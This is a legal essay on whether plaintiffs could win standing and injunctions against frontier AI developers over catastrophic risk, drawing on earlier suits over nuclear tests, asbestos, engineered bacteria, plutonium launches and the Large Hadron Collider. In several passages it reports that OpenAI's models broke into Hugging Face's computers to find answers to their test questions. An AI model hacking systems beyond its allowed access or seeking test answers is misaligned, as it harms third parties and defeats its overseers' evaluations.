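Federal courts normally refuse to hear a generalized grievance, a complaint that the plaintiff shares with the public at large. Applied literally to extinction, the rule would have the strange result that a family could sue a company that threatened to poison only them, but not one that threatened to poison everybody, because no victim could show that her injury differed from anyone else's.

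An injury seems no less personal because other people suffer it too. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), a group of voters wanted the Federal Election Commission to make a lobbying organisation disclose its donors and spending. The Supreme Court let them sue even though every voter in the country lacked the same information. Justice Breyer wrote that a widely shared harm can support standing if it is concrete, and he gave a mass tort, in which one wrong injures thousands of people, as an obvious example. Justice Scalia dissented but agreed about mass torts, because each victim is hurt in his own body. If two of them suffer burnt arms, he wrote, "they are different arms". By that reasoning, a death in an engineered pandemic is an injury to the particular person who dies, however many others die too. *Massachusetts v. EPA* supports the same view. Rising seas threaten coasts all over the world, but Massachusetts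 owned some of the threatened coast, and the majority said that the state's interest was not reduced because others shared the risk.

Under *Lujan*, a person has no case if he claims only the interest every citizen has in the proper application of the law and seeks an order that would benefit him no more directly than it benefits the public. A halt to dangerous training would benefit everyone about equally. Chief Justice Roberts, dissenting in *Massachusetts*, thought global warming was inconsistent with the requirement of a particular injury because it harms humanity at large. The D.C. Circuit reasoned similarly in *Center for Biological Diversity v. Department of the Interior* (2009). It refused to hear an argument that a federal plan for offshore oil would injure the plaintiffs by warming the planet, because they would suffer no more than the rest of the world's population.

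The *Lujan* rule fits AI cases badly. It describes plaintiffs who object that officials are disobeying the law but are not otherwise affected, whereas someone who expects an AI system to kill her alleges harm to herself. The D.C. Circuit's climate decision is the more serious obstacle because it concerned physical harm, but it does not bind courts in California or Hawaii.

Those courts follow the Ninth Circuit, which took the opposite view of widely shared harm in *Juliana v. United States* (2020). Twenty-one young people sued the federal government for promoting fossil fuels. One had left her home because water was running short, and another had repeatedly fled floods. All three judges accepted that these injuries were personal, even though climate change was hurting many other people too. Otake required Hunt to show a difference between himself and other residents, which is hard to reconcile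 with *Juliana* if she meant the requirement to apply to physical harm. But the *Juliana* plaintiffs had already been harmed, unlike a person who fears a future AI system. That person's main difficulty is showing that the harm is likely enough to meet the demanding standard in *Clapper*. A judge who doubts the danger may call it "generalized" when he means that it is remote.

Congress could also make it easier to show an injury. *Akins* and *Massachusetts* both rested on federal statutes that gave people a right to sue. If a law required developers to publish their safety tests and let anyone sue for the results, being denied those results would probably count as an injury, as it did in *Akins*, but the judge would order the developer only to publish them.

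### Tracing the harm to a developer

For standing, the injury must be fairly traceable to the defendant. This test is looser than proximate cause, the closer connection that most negligence claims need. The Supreme Court said in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014) that Article III does not require proximate cause. A developer need not be the only or last cause of a disaster to meet this test.

When a person misuses a model, the causal chain includes someone the developer does not control. Several suits over past violence show what a plaintiff would need to prove. The widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. Her complaint alleges that ChatGPT gave the accused gunman "input and information" in the months, days and minutes before the attack, according to EIN Presswire's *Lawsuit* (2026). OpenAI says the chatbot gave out facts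 anyone could find and did not promote harm. In another federal suit, the estate of a man who killed his mother and then himself alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusion that she was spying on him. Judge Richard Seeborg let that case go ahead in April 2026 (Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*), but he was deciding only whether it duplicated a suit in state court and did not need to rule on causation.

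Both cases involve a victim, a user, and a record of what the chatbot told the user. A plaintiff who fears a future pandemic could use such records the way the states used past response rates in the census case. The records might persuade a judge that chatbots will harm more people in distress, but they would be very weak evidence of whether anyone will manage to make a pathogen.

The causal chain is shorter when the model itself does the damage. On 22 July 2026, OpenAI said its own models had carried out the attack on Hugging Face, according to *НКО подала в суд на OpenAI из-за взлома Hugging Face* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Moskovsky Komsomolets that recounts CNBC's reporting. OpenAI could still argue that Hugging Face's security was poor, but under *Lexmark* that argument would not defeat standing.

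Before a catastrophe, however, nobody knows whose model will cause it. If five companies are building similar systems and one system kills the plaintiff, the other four companies will have had nothing to do with her death. If she defines her injury as the death, she cannot say that any one company will probably cause it. If she defines it as the danger she already lives under, every company that adds to the danger is a cause, but she then faces the D.C. Circuit's objection that a risk is abstract until something happens. Models that anyone may download and alter add a further step to the causal chain, because a stranger's changes may make the model dangerous after the developer has lost control of the copy.

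### When one developer stops and the others carry on

Hunt asked for an order covering one company in one state. That order would have done almost nothing to protect Hawaii from a catastrophe, even if OpenAI had been the only AI developer in the world, because a pandemic that began elsewhere would still reach the state. It was somewhat better suited to his local complaints about jobs and culture.

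The more useful order would stop one developer everywhere. If five developers contribute equally to a 1 percent chance of disaster and the other four change nothing, that order cuts the chance to 0.8 percent. If half of the stopped company's share of the danger moves to its rivals, along with its engineers and customers, the chance falls only to 0.9 percent. It might not fall at all if the rivals hurry to take its place. But a company at the front of a race may be making the others move faster, and stopping it would then reduce the danger by more than its own share. A plaintiff would need evidence of which outcome is likely, and economists could plausibly argue either way.

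*Massachusetts* gives more support than Otake acknowledged to a plaintiff who argues that a drop from 1 percent to 0.8 percent is enough. The government had argued that emissions from China and India would outweigh any domestic cut. The majority replied that a domestic cut would slow the growth in global emissions "no matter what happens elsewhere". It also wrote that "the risk of catastrophic harm, though remote, is nevertheless real", and that regulation would reduce that risk to some extent. This is about as close as the Supreme Court has come to describing the injury that an AI plaintiff fears. But the Court had already found that the sea had taken some of the state's land, so the remote catastrophe was not the only injury.

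Otake was right that Massachusetts had a procedural right and Hunt did not, but it is less certain that the result depended on that right. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), a group of states, New York City and three land trusts asked a federal court to cap the emissions of five power companies, which together produced about 2.5 percent of the carbon dioxide that people emit worldwide. The plaintiffs relied on nuisance law and had no procedural right. The justices split four to four on whether federal courts could hear the case, which left in place a lower court's ruling that they could but set no precedent. All eight justices then rejected the claim because Congress had given the Environmental Protection Agency authority over those emissions.

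The law is less favorable to plaintiffs in the Ninth Circuit. *Washington Environmental Council v. Bellon* (2013) held that conservation groups could not trace local climate damage to five oil refineries in Washington State, whose share of global emissions was too small to make a detectable difference. The leading AI developers are in a different position because there are only a handful of them, and they have warned that a single company's model could be dangerous. Unlike a refinery owner, a frontier developer therefore cannot say with much confidence that it would not cause the harm on its own.

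If all the leading companies are sued together, as the nonprofits in San Francisco have done with five, a defendant can't simply argue that an order against it alone would leave its rivals free to cause the same harm. OpenAI made a similar argument when California's attorney general sued it over the Hugging Face attack. A spokesman complained that the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem that all the main laboratories face, according to TV3's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*, a Lithuanian broadcaster's report that draws on AFP. If every main laboratory were in the case, a judge could consider what one order against all of them would achieve.

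Suing several AI developers together would still leave out others that could cause the catastrophe, including Chinese companies, which also train capable models, and American start-ups that do not exist yet. The court must also have personal jurisdiction, meaning power over each defendant, which usually requires that the company have its home in the state or that the claim arise from what it did there. OpenAI has argued, in opposing another plaintiff's request for a restraining order, that a court without this power cannot enjoin it. Northern California is therefore the natural place to sue. A defendant could also object that separate companies running separate projects do not belong in one federal lawsuit, because the rules on joining defendants require a common transaction or series of events.

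A broader order is also harder for a court to supervise. In *Juliana*, the Ninth Circuit accepted that the injuries were personal but dismissed the case by two votes to one because it thought no court could supervise the remedy. The plaintiffs wanted the government to draw up a plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions, and their own experts said that solving the problem would require transforming the country's energy system. Judge Josephine Staton dissented, comparing the government to one that shuts down its only defences as an asteroid approaches. She thought that slowing the damage noticeably would be remedy enough.

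A ban on training models above a certain capability would be much simpler to write than the energy plan sought in *Juliana*, and courts routinely order private companies not to do something. If the plaintiffs wanted the judge to decide when models were safe enough for training to resume, the order would be much more like the one sought there. An order narrow enough for a judge to manage may be too narrow to prevent the catastrophe.

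### Who might sue

An ordinary resident could improve on Hunt's complaint by alleging that she herself would die and by suing all the main developers. She would still have to show that the danger is near, and other courts share Otake's impatience with allegations that rest on "could" and "may". In *Thele v. Google* (July 2026), a federal judge in California dismissed claims that Google's Gemini "could have" gathered sensitive facts from users' private messages. The law blog Inside Class Actions reads the ruling as requiring plaintiffs to plausibly allege what an AI tool actually did.

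Plaintiffs can show standing more easily when the threat comes from a specific person. In April 2026 a woman suing as Jane Doe asked a California court to cut off one user's access to ChatGPT (*Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order*, 2026). According to her *Complaint* (2026), his harassment reached her parents and oldest friends, and police arrested him in January on charges that included bomb threats. She filed in state court, but she would have had little trouble showing federal standing, because the threat was to her and came from a man she could name. Because the threat came from one man, the order she sought was also narrow.

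For about forty years, advocacy groups without an injured member relied on *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982). A housing organisation in Virginia sued a landlord who gave Black and white applicants different answers about which apartments were available. The organisation ran a counselling service for people looking for homes, and it had to spend money finding and countering the landlord's lies. The Supreme Court held that this drain on its resources was an injury. Lower courts extended the idea until some groups could sue by showing that they had shifted staff to fight a policy they disliked.

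The Supreme Court rejected that basis for standing in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). Medical associations opposed to abortion challenged the approval of the drug mifepristone, claiming standing partly because they had spent heavily on studies and public education about it. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for a unanimous Court, held that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning against the defendant's action. He called *Havens* an unusual case because the landlord had directly interfered with the counselling service's work, much as a manufacturer injures a shop by selling it defective goods.

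Most AI safety groups are on the wrong side of that line because they do research and campaigning. A group that offered a practical service might be on the right side. For example, a charity that maintains free security software and has to remove malicious code planted in it by a developer's agents would have an injury like the one in *Havens*, but only from the planted code. A group can also sue on behalf of a member who has standing herself, but in a suit over a catastrophe, that member would face the same problems as the resident. *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, chose a California state court when it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in September 2026. These limits on standing may help explain that choice.

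**A company that an AI agent has already hacked.** Unlike the other candidates, Hugging Face has already been injured, and the defendant has admitted that its models did it. Hugging Face could sue for damages in federal court without much argument over standing. An injunction would be harder to get because of *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983). Police officers stopped Adolph Lyons over a burnt-out tail light and choked him until he passed out. He sued for damages and for an order barring chokeholds unless someone was threatening the officers with deadly force. The trial judge granted a preliminary injunction, but the Supreme Court overturned it, 5–4. It held that Lyons could seek damages for the choking but not an injunction, because he had not shown that the police would probably choke him again. Justice Thurgood Marshall noted in dissent that chokeholds had killed 16 people since 1975.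 He argued that under the majority's reasoning nobody could ever get the practice stopped, since no one can prove that he will be the next victim.

In *Raw Story v. OpenAI* (2024), a court applied similar logic to an AI company. Loeb & Loeb's *Raw Story Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (2024) reports that news sites argued the current version of ChatGPT would probably copy their articles because earlier versions had plagiarised heavily. JURIST's *US judge dismisses media outlets' copyright suit against OpenAI* (2024) explains that the judge found no substantial risk of this, because the training data was so vast that the model was unlikely to reproduce any particular article.

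Hugging Face would have better arguments than Lyons or the news sites. OpenAI's models went there to look for answers to their test questions in its databases, and models under test might well have reason to do so again. TV3 reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also says the attack was one of 80 known incidents. If OpenAI replied that it had since fixed its safeguards, a court would be sceptical of a defendant that stopped only when sued, though less so if the repairs came before the lawsuit.

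If Hugging Face won, the order would forbid OpenAI to let its models break into Hugging Face's computers, or perhaps anyone's. Because a plaintiff needs standing for each form of relief, standing to sue over a hack would not let Hugging Face sue to prevent a pandemic. To get an order halting OpenAI's training, Hugging Face would have to persuade the judge that no narrower order would keep OpenAI's agents out of its computers.

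**A state.** In *Massachusetts*, the Supreme Court said that states deserve "special solicitude" on standing, partly because they gave up the power to protect their territory by force when they joined the Union. A state can also sue a private company in federal court as *parens patriae*, to protect the health and welfare of its residents in general. Suing in this role helps with the generalized grievance problem, since speaking for the public is part of a state's job. A state also suffers its own injury when someone breaks its laws.

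States' advantage in establishing standing may be shrinking. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), three justices urged lower courts to leave special solicitude "on the shelf". Governments must also plead real harm, as other plaintiffs do. A judge dismissed the federal government's suit against Hawaii, finding no injury, causation or redressability. The judge treated the government's claims of damage to sovereignty, energy policy and commerce as mere legal conclusions, according to Jones Day's *Federal Court Dismisses Government's Attempt to Block Hawaii's Climate Change Lawsuit* (2026).

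States suing AI developers have so far preferred their own courts, but a defendant can sometimes move such a case to federal court. OpenAI did this with Florida's suit in July 2026, arguing that one of the suit's ten counts depended on a federal law about children's privacy, and Florida asked the judge to send the case back (Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT as*). Moving a case limits what a developer can gain from the arguments that defeated Hunt, because a federal judge who finds that the plaintiff lacks Article III standing will usually return the case to state court, where it continues.

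## Earlier lawsuits to stop feared catastrophes

People asked American judges to prevent disasters long before AI was a common concern. In the six disputes described here, plaintiffs feared a major earthquake, an outbreak of cancer, the uncontrolled spread of bacteria, the end of the world and, in two cases, plutonium falling from the sky. They won one of the six and got part of what they wanted in another.

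Five of the six suits relied on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), the statute behind the sonar dispute in *Winter*. NEPA requires a federal agency to publish a detailed study, called an environmental impact statement, before it takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment. Once the agency has properly studied the harm, NEPA allows it to proceed even if the action will cause that harm. Plaintiffs who wanted to stop a bomb or a rocket therefore had to argue that the agency's study was inadequate.

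### A nuclear test in the Aleutians

In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission, which tested American nuclear weapons, planned to explode a five-megaton warhead, code-named Cannikin, deep beneath Amchitka, an island off Alaska. Eight environmental groups sued that summer. They feared that the blast would trigger a great earthquake, send a tsunami across the Pacific and leak radioactive water into the sea. They argued mainly that the Commission's impact statement played down these dangers.

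The best evidence was in the government's own files, because officials had also reviewed the test in secret. In August, Judge George Hart ended the groups' search for those papers and ruled for the government without giving reasons. The D.C. Circuit reversed him in October, holding that an impact statement must at least identify responsible scientific opinion that disagrees with the agency. The government then argued that it could withhold the papers even from a judge, and lost. Hart released some of them on 1 November, five days before the blast. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Project Cannikin and the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971), the groups may have lost the case because of the delay.

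The papers contradicted the public study on several points. The Commission had written that radioactive groundwater would most probably take a thousand years or more to reach the sea. Russell Train, who chaired the federal Council on Environmental Quality, relied on government geologists who thought the water could get there within ten years, at perhaps 100,000 times the permitted concentration. Train also described a theory, which the Commission had not mentioned, that smaller shocks can add up to a great earthquake. Justice William Douglas described these differences in his dissent when the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court.

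In *The Committee for Nuclear Responsibility, Inc. v. Seaborg* (1971), the D.C. Circuit refused to stop a nuclear test three days before it took place, though it agreed that there was a "substantial question" about whether the test was legal. The judges said that they could not resolve the case after a hurried look at several hundred pages of technical documents. The government had told them that stopping the test would waste at least $118 million, delay a missile defence system by a year or more, and might damage arms talks. The judges gave the money less weight than the security claims, which they admitted they "obviously can not appraise". They also admitted that they could not calculate the dangers of the test, but they gave the government's fears more weight than the plaintiffs'.

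The government had also made stopping more expensive while the case was pending. On about 26 October it began filling the test hole with gravel, after which it could not practically recover the warhead. An AI developer could similarly argue that stopping a half-finished training run would be wasteful.

The Supreme Court heard the groups on a Saturday morning, with the warhead due to explode that afternoon. With two seats vacant, the justices voted four to three not to intervene, and the majority gave no reasons. Justices Brennan and Marshall would have halted the test until the Court decided whether to take the case, because after the explosion there would be nothing left to stop. The warhead exploded on schedule and did not cause a great earthquake or a destructive tsunami. The U.S. District Court for the District of Alaska had already denied the Aleut League a preliminary injunction in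 a separate suit, *Aleut League v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971).

### Asbestos in Lake Superior

The Reserve Mining Company processed iron ore at Silver Bay, Minnesota, and with the state's permission had been dumping the waste in Lake Superior for years, eventually about 67,000 tons a day. Local people complained that it clouded the water and killed fish, and the federal government sued in February 1972. The case became mostly about cancer risk after June 1973, when, according to a timeline in *Environmental Justice*, federal and state regulators announced that drinking water along the shore contained high concentrations of fibres similar to asbestos.

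Doctors knew that workers who breathed asbestos developed cancer, but not whether swallowing it was dangerous, or at what dose. Researchers found almost no fibres in tissue from people who had died after drinking Duluth's water for many years, which helped the company but didn't settle the question. More than 100 witnesses testified, and the record ran to some 18,000 pages, according to 下村's Japanese law journal article on the case, *リザーブ・マイニング （Reserve Mining） 事件*.

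On 20 April 1974, Judge Miles Lord ordered Reserve Mining to stop its discharges immediately. The plant closed, but appeals judges suspended his order two days later. In June they extended the suspension for 70 days, on condition that the company promptly prepare a plan to deal with the discharges (Environmental Law Reporter's *Reserve Mining Co. v. United States* (1974)). They thought the plaintiffs had not proved a demonstrable hazard.

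The following March the Eighth Circuit (1975) upheld the injunction but changed its terms. It held that the discharges posed a potential threat to public health "of sufficient gravity to be legally cognizable", although the judges could not say that harm was more likely than not. The federal water law let the government act against pollution "endangering" health, and they read that word to include an unproven risk. But the danger was neither imminent nor certain, as Resources' *Compromise on taconite* recounts, so it did not justify shutting a plant that produced 12 percent of the country's iron ore. The court gave the company a reasonable time to move its dumping onshore.

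That took until 1980. Meanwhile, the appeals court told the Army Corps of Engineers to supply the affected towns with safe water, and it removed Judge Lord from the case for bias and for disregarding its rulings (Environmental Law Reporter's *Reserve Mining Co. v. Lord* (1976)). Later studies did not find a clear rise in cancer in Duluth that could be attributed to the water.

*Reserve Mining* is the most encouraging of these cases for a plaintiff suing an AI developer. The judges ordered a private company to change its operations because of a harm that might never happen. But they did so after a full trial and gave the company years to comply, and the only immediate shutdown lasted about two days.

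### Bacteria on a potato field

Some bacteria that live on leaves help frost form. In the early 1980s, scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, deleted the gene responsible and wanted to spray the altered bacteria on a small plot of potatoes to see whether the plants would survive colder nights. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that oversaw such work, approved what would have been one of the first deliberate releases of a genetically engineered organism. The Foundation on Economic Trends, a group led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin, sued. It feared that the bacteria would spread beyond the plot, displace their natural relatives and perhaps affect the weather, because natural ice-forming bacteria may help rain form.

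The Foundation had no evidence that any of this would happen, but in May 1984 Judge John Sirica found that NIH had approved the Berkeley release, and begun approving others, without the review that NEPA required (Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1984)). He issued a preliminary injunction against the experiment and the approval of any similar ones. On appeal, the D.C. Circuit agreed that NIH had not adequately assessed whether it needed a full impact statement, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985). The court kept the ban on the Berkeley experiment but lifted the ban on approving others, which it thought too broad.

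The victory delayed the testing. By 1986 the Environmental Protection Agency had taken over the decision and granted a permit for a test of altered bacteria. Rifkin's group sued again and lost (Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986)). In April 1987 a California company sprayed the bacteria on strawberries, and the Berkeley team sprayed its potatoes a few days later. Nobody found any of the feared effects.

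### Plutonium on the launch pad

NASA's *Galileo* probe to Jupiter and its *Cassini* probe to Saturn both ran on electricity made from the heat of decaying plutonium, because sunlight that far out was too weak for the solar panels of the time. *Galileo* carried about 50 pounds of plutonium and *Cassini* about 72. Opponents feared that a launch accident would scatter it over Florida. The space shuttle *Challenger* had blown apart after liftoff in 1986, and *Galileo* was to launch on another shuttle. Both probes would also swing past the Earth to gain speed, and a mistake during a flyby could have sent one into the atmosphere.

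Rifkin's group and two others sued over *Galileo* in Washington in 1989, and the Hawaii County Green Party sued over *Cassini* in Honolulu in 1997. Both suits argued that NASA had not met its duties under NEPA. But by then NASA had published impact statements that discussed these accidents and quantified the risks. For *Cassini*, it estimated the odds of an accidental plunge during the flyby at less than one in a million. Critics disputed the estimates, but they could not argue, as Rifkin had about the bacteria, that the agency had failed to examine the risks. A few days before each launch was due, the judge refused to stop it. Both probes launched safely, passed the Earth without incident, and ended their missions by burning up in the atmospheres of the planets they studied.

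### A machine that might swallow the Earth

The Large Hadron Collider, a 17-mile ring under the border between France and Switzerland, belongs to CERN, an organisation of European governments. Physicists use it to smash particles together at high speed. Under some theories, the collisions could produce microscopic black holes. Physicists expected any such hole to vanish at once, but a few critics worried that one might survive and grow until it consumed the planet.

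Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, sued in Honolulu in March 2008. They could not easily reach CERN through an American court, so they also sued the American agencies that had helped pay for its collider, arguing that NEPA required an impact statement. According to the Honolulu Advertiser, Wagner believed that an order against the Energy Department and Fermilab, the American laboratory helping to supply the magnets, would stop the whole project. The United States had contributed about $531 million, less than 10 percent of the cost (Legal Planet's *Can NEPA save the world?*). Judge Helen Gillmor decided that this share was too small to bring the collider under NEPA and dismissed the case, though she wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists".

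The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in 2010 for a different reason. It found that Wagner lacked standing because he had not shown a "credible threat of harm" and the United States did not control the collider (text printed in Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court*, 2010). By then the collider was running at half its designed energy (*LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court*).

Opponents in Europe did no better. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, describes three attempts:

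- A Swiss court dismissed a suit because CERN's treaty with Switzerland makes it immune from legal process there.
- The European Court of Human Rights rejected a request for emergency measures in a short e-mail that gave no reasons.
- In Germany, a plaintiff tried to make the government use its membership of CERN to keep the machine below full power. After losing in the lower courts, she went to the Federal Constitutional Court.

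That court refused to take up her complaint in February 2010. It said she had to show some conceivable link between the experiments and the disaster, even when the feared harm was the destruction of the Earth. As of November 2026, seventeen years after the collider's first collisions, the disaster had not happened.

### Judging how the scientists reached their answer

No judge in the collider suits had to decide whether the machine was safe. Eric Johnson, a law professor at the University of North Dakota, asked what a judge should do if one ever had to decide that question. A judge cannot check the physics, and the experts on each side have something at stake, either their careers or, if they believe the warnings, their lives. Johnson thought that judges who always found a reason not to hear such cases would put scientists' decisions beyond the law. But if judges halted every project they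 could not understand, any objector could stop any sufficiently complicated experiment.

Johnson proposed that judges examine how the scientists had made their safety assessment. A judge who can't tell whether an equation is right can still find out who wrote it, how quickly, under what pressure, and with what stake in the answer. He grouped these questions under four headings and applied each to CERN.

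1. **The theory may be too new to rely on.** In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later theorists showed that this one might. In 2003 the reassurance was that any black hole would evaporate, until a leading physicist questioned that too. By 2008 the argument depended partly on observations of eight white dwarf stars.
2. **The people who did the work may have made ordinary mistakes.** Before an earlier collider opened on Long Island, a safety report put the risk of catastrophe, on one set of assumptions, at less than 1 in 5,000 and called this "a comfortable margin of error". After the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent criticised the reasoning, its authors revised the figure to 1 in 50,000.
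3. **The group may have talked itself into confidence.** Johnson pointed to the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, which investigators blamed on NASA's culture as much as on the piece of foam that hit the wing.
4. **The assessors may have had something to gain.** Every author of the two main papers on black holes at the collider had ties to CERN. Johnson remarked that a drug company that assessed its own product this way would cause a scandal.

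He supported this with a piece of arithmetic from three Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. When an expert calculates the chance of a disaster, the figure holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an expert puts the danger at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the expert's argument is flawed, in which case the danger is 1 in 1,000. The overall danger is then about one in a million, a thousand times the expert's estimate, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

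Johnson himself raised the objection that a judge could halt anything if past errors, such as the belief that the Sun went round the Earth, were reason to doubt scientists now. He answered that a court should look for specific signs of weakness, such as a theory that has changed several times in a decade. A physicist might also object that a critic who suspects a mistake should point to it. Johnson thought this a fair rule for physicists arguing among themselves, but not when one side proposes to expose everyone else to the risk.

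The formula reveals a more serious weakness in his proposal. Inspecting the process can show that an assurance is unreliable, which raises the chance that the argument is flawed, but it tells us very little about how dangerous the project is if the argument fails. If that risk is also one in a billion, the flaw makes no difference. The plaintiff has to prove that harm is likely, and discrediting the other side's reassurance doesn't prove it. Nearly every large project would also look bad under some of Johnson's headings, since the people who build a thing usually know each other and want it to work. He admitted that his own preliminary review looked "unpromising for CERN", though he took no position on whether a judge should stop the machine. The machine's safe record since then shows how easily his method could stop something harmless, though it doesn't refute him, because a machine with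 a one in a million chance of disaster would very probably have the same record.

Johnson also assumed a lenient test for the injunction, under which a plaintiff who faces much greater hardship than the defendant need only raise "serious questions" about the merits. Since *Winter*, federal judges have disagreed about how much of that test survives.

### What the winners had

| Dispute | Main claim | Defendant | Harm already measured | Result |
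|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amchitka test, 1971 | Inadequate impact statement | Federal agency | None | Lost, 4–3 |
| Lake Superior, 1974–75 | Water pollution law, air pollution rules and public nuisance | Private company | Fibres in drinking water, but no illness | Partly won: company had to move its dumping, but got time |
| Engineered bacteria, 1984–85 | Inadequate environmental review | Federal agency | None | Won, until the government did a proper review |
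| *Galileo*, 1989 | Breach of NEPA | Federal agency | None | Lost |
| *Cassini*, 1997 | Breach of NEPA | Federal agency | None | Lost |
| Large Hadron Collider, 2008–10 | No impact statement | Federal agencies and CERN | None | Lost |

Five sets of plaintiffs made claims under NEPA, and only one won. It won because NIH had hardly studied the risk. Judges were reluctant to call an agency's study inadequate when it was long and published, and the Amchitka judges refused to stop the test despite their doubts. The same strategy would be harder now, because the Supreme Court told judges in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) to give agencies substantial deference over what their impact statements cover. It would also be of little use against an AI developer, because NEPA binds federal agencies and not private companies. Federal money might not change that, since $531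 million was not enough to make NEPA apply in the collider case.

The disruption an order would cause probably mattered as much as the law. Rifkin's group delayed a small experiment, and the university could wait. Stopping the Amchitka test would have held up a weapons programme, and missing a launch window would have forced NASA to wait until the planets lined up again. In the Lake Superior case, the judges rewrote the order to keep the plant open. A halt to frontier AI training would be far more expensive than any of these interruptions.

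It is less clear whether having a government as the defendant helped or hurt the plaintiffs. They could use NEPA against a federal defendant, but that defendant could also invoke national security, as the Atomic Energy Commission did. An AI company cannot invoke it with the same authority, though the government could join the case and do so on the company's behalf. The only plaintiffs who won a lasting order against a private company included the United States and three states. They also had measurable evidence. Nobody had shown that Duluth's water made anyone ill, but the fibres in it could be counted, and doctors already knew that inhaled asbestos killed people.

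The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gives an AI plaintiff evidence similar to the fibres in the asbestos case, because OpenAI admits the attack happened but its wider meaning is disputed. In the asbestos case, however, the open question was whether a known cause of cancer was also dangerous when swallowed. No AI system has yet caused deaths on the scale that the plaintiffs fear, so there is no similar proven danger to reason from.

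Defendants in an AI case will no doubt point out that five of the six projects went ahead and none of the feared disasters happened. This is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because the record could never include a case in which the world ended. Also, if each of the five projects had carried a 1 percent chance of disaster, there would still have been about a 95 percent chance that all five ended safely, so their safe endings cannot show that the next warning of a 1 percent risk is mistaken.

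The biggest difference between these cases and a suit against an AI developer is that the earlier defendants gave assurances of safety, while leading AI developers have warned in public that their technology could be catastrophic. The Atomic Energy Commission wrote that it expected "no significant environmental impact" from its test's seismic activity, and CERN said that its collider presented "no conceivable danger". The Amchitka plaintiffs needed four months and two appeals to find out that officials had private doubts, and those doubts helped to persuade the D.C. Circuit that the test might be illegal. A plaintiff suing an AI developer would have similar evidence from the start. The developer could reply that it was describing the technology in general, and that its own precautions are good enough. Johnson's method is well suited to testing that reply, because most developers test their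 own models, and a judge needs no technical training to find out how long the testers had or whether a manager overruled them.

A plaintiff in an AI case may also not know when to sue, because a company can begin training a model without telling anyone. The plans for the Amchitka test and the two launches were public months in advance, although the government did not set the day of the test until late October.

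## Which legal wrong a plaintiff could prove

NEPA binds only federal agencies, so a plaintiff seeking to stop a private AI developer must find another law that the developer is breaking or is about to break. An injunction enforces a legal right, so a judge who thinks a company is endangering everyone still can't grant one without a law against what the company is doing. That is why the Winter test requires a plaintiff to show likely success on the merits as well as harm.

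Some plaintiffs have cited the danger of catastrophe in lawsuits over an unrelated wrong. In 2023 a group of anonymous internet users asked a federal court in California to freeze the development and sale of OpenAI's products until the company took precautions such as setting up an independent council to approve their uses. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*, they compared AI to a plane that over half of surveyed experts thought had at least a 10 percent chance of crashing and killing everyone aboard. But their legal claim was that OpenAI had collected people's data without consent, and proving it would have won them an order about the data.

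In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, Hetzscholdt (2026) draws a similar distinction about the San Francisco suit. He thinks the plaintiffs have substantial evidence of safety problems but will find it much harder to show that the law lets a court suspend a whole category of technology.

### The forecast in Musk v. OpenAI

In his suit against OpenAI, Musk argued that it had taken his donations on the understanding that it would remain a charity, and that its conversion would breach a charitable trust, a binding duty to use property for a charitable purpose. In March 2025 Judge Gonzalez Rogers denied his motion for a preliminary injunction. She found the founders' early emails suggestive but not enough to prove that a trust existed, and called his chance of success on that claim "a toss-up".

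She also wrote that the other Winter factors depended on whether there was a trust. If there was, protecting it would serve the public interest and the hardships would favour Musk. Otherwise, OpenAI was not breaching anything by converting. A plaintiff trying to prevent a catastrophe faces a similar problem, although some federal courts accept a weaker showing on the merits when the hardships strongly favour the plaintiff.

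The judge offered a faster trial instead of an injunction. On 18 May 2026 a federal jury ruled against Musk (Stempel 2026, *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The verdict doesn't show whether "toss-up" was a good forecast, because either outcome would have been consistent with it. But an injunction would have frozen OpenAI's conversion for 14 months based on a claim that the jury then rejected.

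### Public nuisance

Public nuisance is the obvious claim for a danger that threatens everyone. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, defines it as an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public, such as public health or safety. In California a private plaintiff has to show roughly the following:

1. The defendant created a condition that harms health or interferes with the use of property, or helped to create it.
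2. The condition affects a whole community or a considerable number of people.
3. The interference is substantial, and it is unreasonable because the harm outweighs the social value of the conduct.
4. The plaintiff suffers a special injury, different in kind from the public's.

The last requirement resembles the federal rule against generalized grievances, but because it is part of nuisance law, a plaintiff can't avoid it by suing in state court. It does not apply to an attorney general.

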